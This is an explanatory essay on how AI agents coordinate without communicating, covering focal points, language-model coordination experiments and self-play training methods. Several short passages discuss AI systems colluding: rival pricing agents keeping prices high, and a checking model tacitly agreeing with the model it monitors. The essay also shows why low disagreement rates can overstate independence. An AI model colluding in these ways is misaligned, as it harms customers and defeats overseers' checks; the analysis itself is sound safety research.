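# Why coordination without communication matters for the safety of deployed AI agents

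## What it means for agents to coordinate without communicating

Coordination without communication, or tacit coordination, means that agents reach compatible choices without exchanging messages about them. In October 2026, three driverless taxis from different companies (a Waymo, an Amazon-owned Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab) got stuck on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars along both sides. According to 世界新聞網's Chinese-language report *誰會讓路？*, the Zoox backed up until a parked car stopped it, while the Waymo kept creeping towards it instead of using the space beside it. A bystander's video ends before showing whether the cars got free.

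Backing up works if the other driver takes the gap, and holding still works if the other driver goes around. It is difficult to choose plans that fit together when neither driver can ask what the other will do.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Examples include a robotaxi deciding when to turn, a program that sets a shop's prices, and a pedestrian at the kerb. Many newer cases involve LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions.

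A channel is any means by which agents can exchange messages before or while they act, such as a radio link between two cars or an email thread between two satellite operators. Merely watching the other agent does not count. A driver who sees an oncoming car slow down has learned something, but the car may have slowed for a pothole. (The border is blurry, since people also slow down in order to let others see them do it.)

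In a coordination game, each agent does best if its choice fits the others' choices, and more than one combination fits. For example, two programs that pass files to each other might each be able to write format A or format B. Both formats work equally well, as long as the two programs use the same one. Anti-coordination is the case where agents do well only if they choose differently. For example, two delivery vans might each be able to take either of two roads, but a road jams if both vans are on it.

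A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, write $s_i^*$ for agent $i$'s choice, $s_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for how well agent $i$ does. The combination is an equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*).$$

"Both A" and "both B" are equilibria, because a program that switches formats on its own produces files its partner cannot read. For the vans, the equilibria in fixed choices are the two ways of splitting up.

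### Two small calculations

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two agents who cannot communicate must each name a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match, so agents who choose at random succeed 1% of the time. With a third agent who must also match, the rate drops to 1 in 10,000.

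Suppose two agents walk towards each other down a corridor, and each flips a coin to decide whether to step to its own left or right. The four combinations are equally likely. The agents pass if both step left or both step right. In the other two cases they end up on the same side, so they block each other half the time.

Two people who block each other's way in a corridor can usually try again. If both flip a coin to choose a side after every failure, the chance that they are still stuck after *n* tries is $(1/2)^n$, which is about 3% after five, and on average they need two tries. The delay is only mildly embarrassing for them, but two vehicles approaching each other at speed may have time for only one try.

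The corridor example also shows that whether a problem calls for coordination or anti-coordination can depend on how the options are labeled. The agents need to match if the options are each agent's own left and right, but they need to differ if the options are the north and south walls. This matters for software because copies of a program follow the same rule. Two copies with the rule "keep to your own right" pass each other every time, while two copies with the rule "keep to the north wall" meet head-on every time, even though neither rule looks wrong before the copies meet.

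### What standard game theory leaves open

The corridor game has three equilibria: both agents step left, both step right, or both flip a fair coin. The coin flip is an equilibrium because an agent facing a coin-flipper does equally well with either step. Knowing the equilibria is not enough to predict which one the agents will reach.

The number game has 100 equilibria in which both agents always name the same fixed number. More generally, it is an equilibrium for both agents to draw at random, with equal chances, from the same set of *k* numbers. Each number in the set then wins with probability 1/*k* and numbers outside it never win, so neither agent gains by changing alone. Every non-empty set of numbers gives an equilibrium, which makes $2^{100} - 1$ of them, or roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. The chance of success ranges from 100% when the set has one number to 1% when it has all 100.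 Aharon and colleagues note that when a game has several Nash equilibria, the theory alone does not predict which will occur.

Two agents trying to name the same number cannot settle on one just by reasoning about each other, however clever they are. Naming 37 is right if the other agent will name 37, which it will do if it expects its partner to name 37, and so on. The same reasoning supports 62 equally well, and continuing it never favours one number over another. Unequal prizes would help (if matching on 7 doubled the prize, both agents would have a reason to say 7), but many practical cases offer no such difference. Agents can instead use something outside the payoffs, such as which options stand out. People tend to converge on numbers like 1, 50 or 100 for this reason, and such options are called focal points.

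Competitive games have misled intuition here, I suspect because so many of AI's famous successes came from them.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore train a strong player without knowing who its opponent will be. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this guarantee disappears when the agents depend on each other to succeed. Two agents can each play their part in a good equilibrium and still fail because the parts come from different equilibria.

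### Where the question came from

AI researchers took up the problem in the 1980s. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986), in *Cooperation Without Communication*, started from the premise that intelligent agents must be able to interact even when they cannot communicate. They asked what each agent may assume about the others, including whether the others' choices are independent of its own, and how well it can do under each assumption. They also extended rationality from single actions to decision procedures, the rules an agent uses to pick its actions.

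The corridor example suggests why that extension might matter. A single step to the right is no better than a single step to the left, but if both agents follow the procedure "always step to your own right", they succeed every time, compared with half the time if both follow "flip a coin". Because the agents can't ask each other which procedure they use, each needs some other reason to believe that its partner uses the same one.

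In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, the same Stanford group (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1984) generalized the earlier work on silent agents to cover communication and promises, and showed that communication can resolve conflicts that silent agents could not. When the agents want the same thing, one can announce what it is about to do and the rest can follow. Hammond and colleagues observe that the leader then has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In the number game, a single message ("37") raises the success rate from 1% to 100%.

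### Why deployed agents lack a channel

There are several quite different reasons to deploy agents without a communication channel, even though one message can do a lot to help them coordinate and current language models handle messages well.

Often the agents have different owners, and nobody has built a link between them. A report on the Austin standoff, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), attributes it to exactly this: each car decides from its own sensors and software and cannot communicate with cars of another brand. (The report is a reposted item and cites no company, so it is thin support for a claim about the cars' engineering.)

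A better documented case comes from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which describes a close pass in late 2025 with a satellite whose operator was not sharing its predicted path. Until five hours before the pass, Starlink expected the two satellites to miss each other by about 9,000 metres. Then the other satellite manoeuvred, reducing the expected distance to about 60 metres. Starlink's satellite reacted within an hour of the manoeuvre being detected, which the company says brought the risk back to zero. Starlink could respond because it had detected the other satellite's move. If both satellites had manoeuvred at the last minute, each would have been avoiding a path that the other had just left.

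Even where operators do talk, the channel may be slow. NASA describes operators deciding by phone or email which spacecraft will move, although some of the spacecraft can already manoeuvre on their own. NASA and SpaceX have agreed that when a NASA spacecraft and a Starlink satellite have a close encounter, the Starlink satellite moves and NASA's spacecraft stays put unless SpaceX says otherwise. The two sides communicated once to solve this version of the corridor problem in advance, so their spacecraft don't need a channel for each encounter.

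Agents that are able to communicate may not have time to do so before they must act. Hammond and colleagues expect better language abilities to remove many coordination failures, except when decisions are split-second or communication requires too many resources. For example, two cars that notice each other a second before reaching a junction don't have time to negotiate, even if they share a language.

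Communication links also tend to break or overload when many agents need them at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before going ahead. Waymo reported in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog whose delays added to the congestion. The overloaded link ran between the cars and the company, so sharing an owner did not protect them. Commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

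The law forbids rival sellers from discussing their prices, even when software sets them. The ban protects customers, who benefit when sellers don't coordinate. But pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

Developers may also isolate agents on purpose. If one AI system checks another's work, a developer has good reason to keep them apart, because the check does little good once the two can agree to approve everything. Privacy can be another reason for isolation, as when two assistants hold confidential information about different clients.

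Some agents must also coordinate with pedestrians. A pedestrian has no radio link to an approaching self-driving car and has never agreed on a protocol with its maker. A wave of the hand works as a message only if the car's software interprets it as the pedestrian meant it.

Agents that cannot communicate can still make correlated decisions. Hammond and colleagues note that such correlation can also arise from a common cause. For two assistants built on the same language model, that cause is their shared training, which can help them choose matching actions but can also lead them to make the same mistake.

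### The ways it goes wrong

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into three kinds, based on what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as in a market that depends on competition.

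Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetrical goals, but they do not share a goal. Hammond and colleagues still treat two self-driving cars on one road as close enough to sharing a goal, since a collision would harm each far more than risky overtaking could benefit it.

An experiment on emergency vehicles illustrates miscoordination. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. Without fine-tuning, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%). With it, they failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, so these results don't measure how often real fleets would disagree. They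 do show that training can make each agent better at following its own country's rules while making the pair much worse at coordinating.

Failures among agents that cannot communicate divide into slightly different categories. Agents may fail to choose matching actions, as in the corridor or on the Austin street. This category covers most miscoordination and also the milder conflicts, such as when two drivers each want to go first but care more about avoiding a crash. Much of the remaining conflict has little to do with a lack of communication. Extortion, for example, requires a channel to carry the threat.

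Agents may also all do the same thing when they should act differently. If fifty assistants each send their user down the faster of two roads, that road will become the slower one. Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity and correlated failures among the network effects that raise risk, rather than as a separate failure mode. But when agents cannot communicate, sameness can be the entire problem, because each assistant gives reasonable advice and none can find out that the other forty-nine are giving it too.

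Finally, agents may coordinate successfully but harm someone else, as when rival pricing programs settle on high prices or a checking system lets through the errors of the system it checks. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that collusion may get worse. An agent that can predict what an unfamiliar car will do at a junction can use much of the same ability to predict a competitor's next price.

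## How agents converge on the same choice: focal points

Suppose two strangers have to meet in New York City tomorrow, but they have not agreed on a time or place and cannot contact each other. The economist Thomas Schelling put this problem to his students in an informal survey. According to the American Economic Association, many said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place in the city would work equally well if both people went there.

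Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) introduced the term focal point for an answer that stands out enough that each person expects the other to pick it. An option's salience is how much it stands out to a given agent or person. A student trying to meet a stranger in New York should go to Grand Central, even if she dislikes it, if she expects the stranger to go there. Someone who has never heard of the station can't use it as a focal point, however prominent it is to New Yorkers.

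Focal points depend on the names and descriptions of the options, which standard game theory usually ignores. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two agents follow the same rule, and that rule ignores what the options are called, they can only choose at random with equal chances. Names let people do better than chance when they need to match. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most say heads and win. If they win only by naming different sides, thinking of heads doesn't help, because both of them think of it.

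### Why people find the same answer

One explanation, cognitive hierarchy theory, is that people make layered guesses about each other. Suppose two people must choose the same item from a list of prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. At the bottom layer, a person picks what she likes. One layer up, a person assumes her partner picks that way, so she chooses whatever she thinks most people like. A person on the next layer expects her partner to have made that guess, and so on. If they all think money is the most popular prize, everyone above the bottom layer chooses money.

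In team reasoning, each person instead asks "what should we do?" and looks for a rule that would work well if both followed it. The rule might be "choose the odd one out", which here leads to "nothing" because the other four options are prizes. Hardly anyone would want "nothing" for its own sake, but this doesn't matter if both people can identify it.

Layered guessing (cognitive hierarchy theory) should lead people towards options that are already popular, while team reasoning can lead them to one that few would otherwise pick. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared the theories in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported layered guessing. People may well use both. On the prize question from these experiments, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose money, as layered guessing predicts.

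*Explaining strategic coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) lists another possible explanation, social projection, in which each player expects others to choose as she does. That expectation is only roughly accurate for people, but it could be very accurate for two copies of one program. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tested a simpler idea, that players choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random. This would explain why people choose the option with the largest prize, but it doesn't favor any option when all the prizes are equal.

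### Four cues, and a measure of agreement

Software needs a more definite rule for finding focal points than "whatever stands out". Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster studied how automated agents could use focal points when communication is poor in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000). They identified four cues, illustrated here by a question from the Nottingham experiment whose options are the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000.

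- **Uniqueness:** the option is the only one with some property. 1979 is the only prime number.
- **Uniqueness complement:** the option is the only one without some property. 2000 is the only year that doesn't begin with 19.
- **Centrality:** the option is the midpoint of a symmetric arrangement. 1980 is in the middle of the list.
- **Extremeness:** the option has the most or the least of some feature. 1978 is the earliest year and 2000 is the latest.

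Between them, the cues pick out four of the five years, so two agents who know all the cues can still choose different years if they apply different ones. When people guessed what a partner would choose, they mostly chose 2000. Many language models chose 1979 because it is prime, which few people would notice.

The Coordination Index measures how well a group agrees. It is the probability that two randomly chosen members of the group made the same choice. If $n$ people choose, and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$, then

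$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose ten people split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four options. The first option contributes 6 × 5 = 30 to the numerator, and the second contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The other two contribute nothing, because the one person who chose each has nobody to match. The denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 32/90, or about 0.36.

A score of 0.36 would be poor with two options but impressive with a hundred, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options, which gives about 1.42 here. On this normalised scale, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores the number of options. The ten people therefore matched about 42% more often than random choosers would.

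### How language models compare with people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had given to people. Fourteen of the questions came from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. Each question came with one of three instructions. Under "pick", the models could choose any option. Under "guess", they predicted what a partner would choose, and under "coordinate", they could earn points only if they and their partner chose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

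The main analysis covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. All are much less capable than the best current systems. The table gives average normalised scores for people and for two of the families. The plain prompt was close to the one people saw, while the "culture" prompt told the model to choose as someone from the city would.

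| City and instruction | People | Llama, plain | Qwen, plain | Llama, culture | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
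| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the plain prompt, both model families scored at least as high as people almost everywhere, and their lead was largest when nobody was trying to coordinate. People agreed barely more than chance when they simply picked, and far more when they tried to match. Qwen's score rose by only 0.15 in each city when it was asked to match, so most of its agreement was present without the instruction.

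The scores in the table are for models from a single family, which tend to give similar answers. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the seven models, people clearly beat the models at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham, but the models remained competitive in Amsterdam.

Newer models coordinate very well with copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on one-shot games, telling each that its partner ran the same model. They rotated the action labels so that always choosing the first option would earn nothing. On their scale, 0 is the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Smaller models' scores varied widely, and many did badly when the players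 had to choose different actions from each other.

Coordination was harder in larger groups. In games between two teams of two or three agents, the highest coordination score among the open-weight models was 0.13 when agents had two actions to choose from. The two models that reached that score fell below zero with three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games because of cost, so the strongest models might do better.

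### Cultural cues and the pull of the centre

The largest gaps between people and models in Aharon and colleagues' study came from three Nottingham questions.

One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On the prize question, people converged on money, with a normalised score of 4.33 out of 5, but the models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models had scored 2.80 when told only to pick, so trying to coordinate did not help them.

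The remaining question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, but the models tended to take whichever option came first. Two agents that do this choose the same option if they see the list in the same order. If each sees its own random order, they match one time in five, which is no better than chance.

The models also leaned towards the centre. When Aharon and colleagues sorted answers by the four cues, people in Nottingham used every cue except uniqueness complement, whereas GPT-oss-120B relied mostly on centrality. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar example from DeepSeek V3.2. The game had eleven equally good outcomes, nine of which lay along a diagonal numbered from 2 to 10. DeepSeek chose 6, the midpoint, reasoning that people often "meet in the middle". Claude Opus 4.5 found different focal points in the same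 game.

The culture prompt helped when the missing cue was familiar. With it, the models nearly always chose Saturday night, and about 95% of pairs matched (a score of 4.74). It didn't help with Florida. Aharon and colleagues also tried a "saliency" prompt, which recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, and an "all-features" prompt, which listed the four cues. Neither made much difference on average.

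The saliency prompt did change the models' answers to the Florida question. They switched almost entirely to Ontario, the only Canadian option, and their score for coordinating with each other rose to 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88. But the people were agreeing on Florida, so a model and a person would almost always have failed to match.

For this reason, the high scores in the table are not evidence that models can coordinate with people. Aharon and colleagues compared samples of human answers with samples that mixed human and GPT-oss-120B answers. Under the "coordinate" instruction, mixing in the model's answers lowered the normalised score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the score fell by only 0.09 and 0.49, so the prompt removed most of the drop in Amsterdam but less than half of it in Nottingham.

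(The culture prompt also told the model that its partner was a human from that city, while the plain prompt had said the partner was another language model. Some of the improvement may come from this change rather than from any attention to culture.)

### Why more reasoning did not help

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale but then chose the first option in the list.

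At other times the extra reasoning led to a clever but obscure answer. With the Nottingham culture prompt and high reasoning, the model often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. A person from Nottingham might recognise both associations, but a partner who picks 2000 because it is a round number won't match 1978.

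As in the number game, the right answer is whatever the partner chooses, so extra reasoning helps an agent only if it helps the agent predict that choice. An agent that thinks for longer may instead find more reasons to prefer different options.

Stronger models may be better at that. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested whether models could converge on an intended word. Prompting models to reason explicitly tended to reduce matches on the wrong words and sometimes increased matches on the right ones, but only the most capable models coordinated successfully as a result. The GPT-oss result therefore may not hold for all language models. In the "zero knowledge" condition, most models matched in only 10% to 30% of trials even when the prompt guided them through the other player's point of view, and almost never with more generic prompts.

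### Bargaining and searching

Many real coordination problems include some conflict of interest. Aharon and colleagues studied such problems with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players divide disks scattered over a nine-by-nine board. Each player privately assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both players lose 20% of its value.

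Every full agreement is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who changes one assignment creates a dispute and loses points. A board with five disks therefore has 32 equilibria in fixed choices, including one in which a single player gets every disk. Players can use distance to choose among them. On one of the boards, assigning each disk to the nearer player gives each player 6 points.

GPT-oss played against recorded choices from university students. The two players' combined total across the games was about 61, compared with 51 when students played each other. If both players claimed every disk, the total was −42. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearer player, a rule that matched what people found natural, did better than GPT-oss. The combined total was 66 with the program in one seat and 76 with it in the other.

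Model size mainly affected the partner's score. GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B each earned about 28.5 points on average with the plain prompt, but the human side earned 18.8 against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one, which was better at avoiding disputes. Increasing the reasoning setting again brought no consistent gain.

Aharon and colleagues then studied search and rescue, using records of 65 missing hikers. They gave a model a terrain map centred on where the search began and had it predict where the hiker was found. In four alternative prompts, they told it to consider how people move and which terrain features stand out. The best of these prompts reduced the average error by only 11 metres over all 65 cases.

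The prompt did help when the hiker was found near a prominent feature, such as a trail junction or a lake. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 classified this way, the average error fell by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. In the 19 cases that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified this way, using a stricter standard, it fell by 203 metres, from 3,086 to 2,882. The 95% confidence intervals for these reductions were wide, at 48 to 292 metres and 13 to 388 metres respectively.

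The prompt improved predictions by 170 metres in 36 cases but by only 11 metres overall, which implies that it made them about 190 metres worse in the other 29. A search team could not know which group its case belonged to, because the models sorted the cases using the location where each hiker was found. The task is also a looser test of coordination than the others, because a lost hiker may be wandering without thinking about where a rescuer will look. Aharon and colleagues warn against using the method as an autonomous search tool.

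### When two agents find different things salient

Aharon and colleagues give a short proof that agents with different ideas of salience need not share a focal point. Let $S_1(e)$ and $S_2(e)$ measure how salient an equilibrium $e$ is to each of two agents, and suppose that each agent plays its part in the equilibrium it finds most salient. Now take a game with two equilibria, where

$$S_1(e_1) \gg S_1(e_2) \quad \text{and} \quad S_2(e_2) \gg S_2(e_1).$$

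Agent 1 plays its part in $e_1$ and agent 2 plays its part in $e_2$, so they fail to match. Adding a little randomness to the scores doesn't help, because it is too small to reverse the gaps between them. Florida and Ontario are a practical example.

Two agents with the same salience function can still fail to coordinate when equilibria tie for the highest score. The proof breaks ties by adding a random amount to each equilibrium's score, which leaves a single winner with probability 1. Both agents must add the same random amounts, because if each drew its own, they could choose different equilibria. The solution therefore relies on something the agents share, such as a list of random numbers installed in both before deployment.

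Agents who disagree about salience can sometimes use symmetry to coordinate. If there are four identical red doors and one green door, one agent may find red more striking and the other green. The agent who prefers red can't indicate which red door it means, so it has at most a one in four chance of matching a partner who also picks a red door at random. Only the green door can be singled out, so both agents can choose it without agreeing on which colour is more striking. This works less well with the list of years, where several options are each special in their own way.

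Repeated interaction can also create shared expectations, but *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that AI partners often failed to adopt the conventions their human partners proposed.

### Does shared training count as coordination?

Two copies of a language model may name the same city because each predicts that the other will name it, or because that city is the model's usual answer.

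People have argued about this distinction in response to a small online experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*. It gave five models from different companies 75 short prompts, and each model scored a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five gave "pond" for "a minor lake". The best model, GPT-5, averaged 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible 4. One commenter objected that the agreement looked like shared bias, since the models could be repeating common patterns without thinking about each other. The experimenter replied that Claude had explicitly looked for a "Schelling point" in its written reasoning, although the prompt had not used that term, but agreed that a baseline without any incentive to match would be useful.

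Ballestero and colleagues ran that comparison with 16 language models and 301 people. They asked open-ended questions, such as to name a city or a colour, and told different groups to give any valid answer, to match a partner's answer or to differ from it. Copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time when asked for any valid answer and 72% when told to match. For people, the figures were 14% and 31%. Agreement between different models rose from 37% to 53%.

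By these figures, the commenter was mostly right about where the agreement comes from, but wrong that it is all shared bias, because the models also change their answers when they are trying to match. When they could simply name any positive number, they said 1 only 5.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% when they were trying to match. That is hard to explain as habit, or even as a guess at the most popular answer, since three other numbers were more popular than 1 when the models weren't trying to match.

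Individual models varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek-70B agreed with itself 37% of the time with no incentive and 74% when told to match. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement fell from 89% to 79% under the same instruction. The instructions made almost no difference to Gemma3-27B, which agreed with itself 92% of the time with no incentive, 92% when told to match and 93% when told to differ, so its high score for matching is not evidence that it coordinates well.

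A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how well it coordinates. Ballestero and colleagues found that when models were told to match, the share of reasoning texts showing strategic thinking about salience rose by 68 percentage points, but agreement rose by only 14. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner but had little average effect on how often they matched. It is therefore hard to attribute the high scores in Sinishaw and colleagues' games to the models' knowledge that they faced a copy. Every model in those games was told this, so there is no comparison group.

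Tacit coordination requires only that the agents' choices fit together, so agreement through shared training counts. It makes no difference to a passenger whether two cars avoided each other by predicting each other's moves or by following the same habit. The cause matters when the situation changes, because agreement from habit may disappear when the partner is a different model or a person, and may persist when everyone would be better off choosing differently.

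Strategic matching also makes it harder to test whether agents are independent, because a test that gives them no reason to agree can miss most of their ability to do so. DeepSeek-70B disagreed with its own copies 63% of the time when it had no reason to match, but only 26% of the time when it had one. A developer who finds that two models often disagree on ordinary questions could therefore be wrong to conclude that one can safely check the other's work.

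## Why learned conventions fail with an unfamiliar partner

A convention is a pattern of behavior that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it, even though a different pattern would have worked as well. Drivers can look up the convention of driving on the right, but artificial agents often learn conventions that nobody chose or wrote down.

Learned conventions can fail with an unfamiliar partner in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward. Developers often train agents in self-play, running each agent with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. But when the agents have to cooperate, each copy adapts to the other's quirks, and the pair can develop a private code. Developers can detect such codes with cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners trained or built separately. Cross-play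 tests zero-shot coordination, the ability to work with a new partner without practicing together first.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they get its prize, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

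Suppose one copy happens to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the others early in self-play. The second copy then earns more by pulling lever 4, so training makes it do so more often, which raises the first copy's average reward from lever 4. Eventually both pull lever 4 every time and earn 1.0. Another training run, with a different random start, may end on lever 7. Agents from these two runs score perfectly with their own copies but earn nothing when paired with each other. Two separate runs settle on the same lever one time in nine, so the average reward for pairing their agents is 1/9, or about 0.11.

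If both agents pulled the 0.9 lever, they would earn 0.9, about eight times as much. Self-play passes it over because a pair that trains together can always get 1.0. The lower prize helps strangers only because it singles out one lever, like the green door among the red ones. (Hu and colleagues assume that the agents share no labels, such as numbers on the levers, which rules out most focal points.)

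### Removing conventions by relabelling

Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' proposed training method, uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. For example, swapping levers 4 and 7 is a symmetry, but swapping lever 4 with the 0.9 lever is not.

The developer first lists the symmetries. In every training episode, the software then draws a random relabelling for each copy separately, so that one copy's "lever 4" may be the second lever on the wall while the other copy's "lever 4" is the ninth. A habit of pulling "lever 4" now pays off only one time in nine, even between copies. The 0.9 lever is unaffected, because no symmetry moves it. Otherwise training proceeds as in self-play. In symbols, Other-Play looks for

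$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies (the rules by which they choose actions), $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $J$ is the expected reward. If an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine, this comes to

$$0.9q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

The value is 0.11 at $q = 0$, 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $q = 1$, so the best policy always pulls the 0.9 lever. Over 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull that lever and still earned 0.9 when paired with separately trained partners.

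Hu and colleagues also prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too. They assume that the agents share no labels and that everyone knows the game. The developers need to agree on a training method, but they don't need to agree on which lever their agents should pull.

Other-Play also requires the developer to know the problem's symmetries. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard, and proposes a method that doesn't need them. Other-Play also only helps if relabelling leaves some good option unchanged. In the corridor problem, stepping left and stepping right are mirror images, so two strangers using Other-Play still block each other half the time.

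### A card game full of private codes

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

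Hints are scarce, so players give them extra meanings. Hu and colleagues found one self-play agent that named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained with SAD, a leading self-play method, averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 with separately trained partners.

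Hanabi's symmetries include the 120 ways of rearranging its five colours. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether each card was playable raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Symmetry was therefore only part of the problem. Agents also coordinated better when training tied their choices more closely to facts about the cards.

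Shuffling the colours did not eliminate every code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is as arbitrary as the others, but it treats all colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't affect it.

### Removing conventions by ignoring what a signal might mean

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach, illustrated with a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but a barrier blocks Bob's view. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the barrier, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob then either guesses the pet, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game, which earns them 0.5.

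Self-play agents use the light because using it doesn't lower their score. About half learn that "on" means dog, and the rest learn that it means cat. Two agents with the same code earn 10 points, and two with opposite codes lose 10, so agents that weren't trained together average about zero. Removing the barrier would have earned them 5 every time.

Off-belief learning stops agents from relying on the light by treating the past and the future differently:

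1. The developer fixes a starting policy, $\pi_0$, that chooses among the legal actions at random.
2. When the agent interprets what its partner has already done, it assumes that $\pi_0$ chose those actions. A random player turns on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. If a hint in Hanabi marks a card as green, the card is still green.
3. When the agent plans ahead, it assumes that both players will follow the new policy, $\pi_1$, that it is learning.
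4. Training adjusts $\pi_1$ towards the actions that earn the most under these two assumptions.

The value of a position is then

$$V(h_i) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)\; V_{\pi_1}(h),$$

where $h_i$ is everything agent $i$ has seen and done, and $h$ is a possible full history of the game. $P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if $\pi_0$ had chosen the past actions, and $V_{\pi_1}(h)$ is the reward to expect from there if both players follow $\pi_1$.

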